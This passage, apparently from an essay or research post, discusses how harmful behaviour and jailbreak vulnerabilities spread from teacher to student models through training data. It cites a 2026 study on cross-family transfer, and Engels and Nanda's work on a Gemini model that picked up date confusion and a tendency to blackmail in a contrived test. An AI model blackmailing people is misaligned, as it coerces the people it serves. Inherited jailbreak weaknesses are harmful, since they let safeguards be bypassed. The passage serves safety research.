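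### Passing on bad behaviour

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies harmful behaviour that spreads through harmless training data, which is closer to a jailbreak than a favourite animal is. For both Qwen and Llama teachers, the most harmful behaviour transferred when a model from the teacher's own family had written the data, but a substantial amount still transferred when another family's model had written it. A shared family seems to help this transfer but isn't essential, as with jailbreaks.

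There is also evidence from inside Google. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that had only learned to imitate example answers. It had several odd traits, and they traced two of them, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in one contrived test, mostly to the teacher model that had written the examples. Filtering out examples that showed unwanted behaviour often worked surprisingly poorly.

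For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining examples must have been enough to pass the traits on, and the new teacher's answers seem to have counteracted their effect. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data were responsible.

A company that trains each new model on answers from an earlier one could pass on jailbreak vulnerabilities, even if the new model is pretrained from scratch. A competitor that trains on the same earlier model's answers could pick up some of them too. To test this, a developer could train two copies of one base model, each on answers from a different model, then check whether each copy shares more vulnerabilities with the model that supplied its training answers than with the other.
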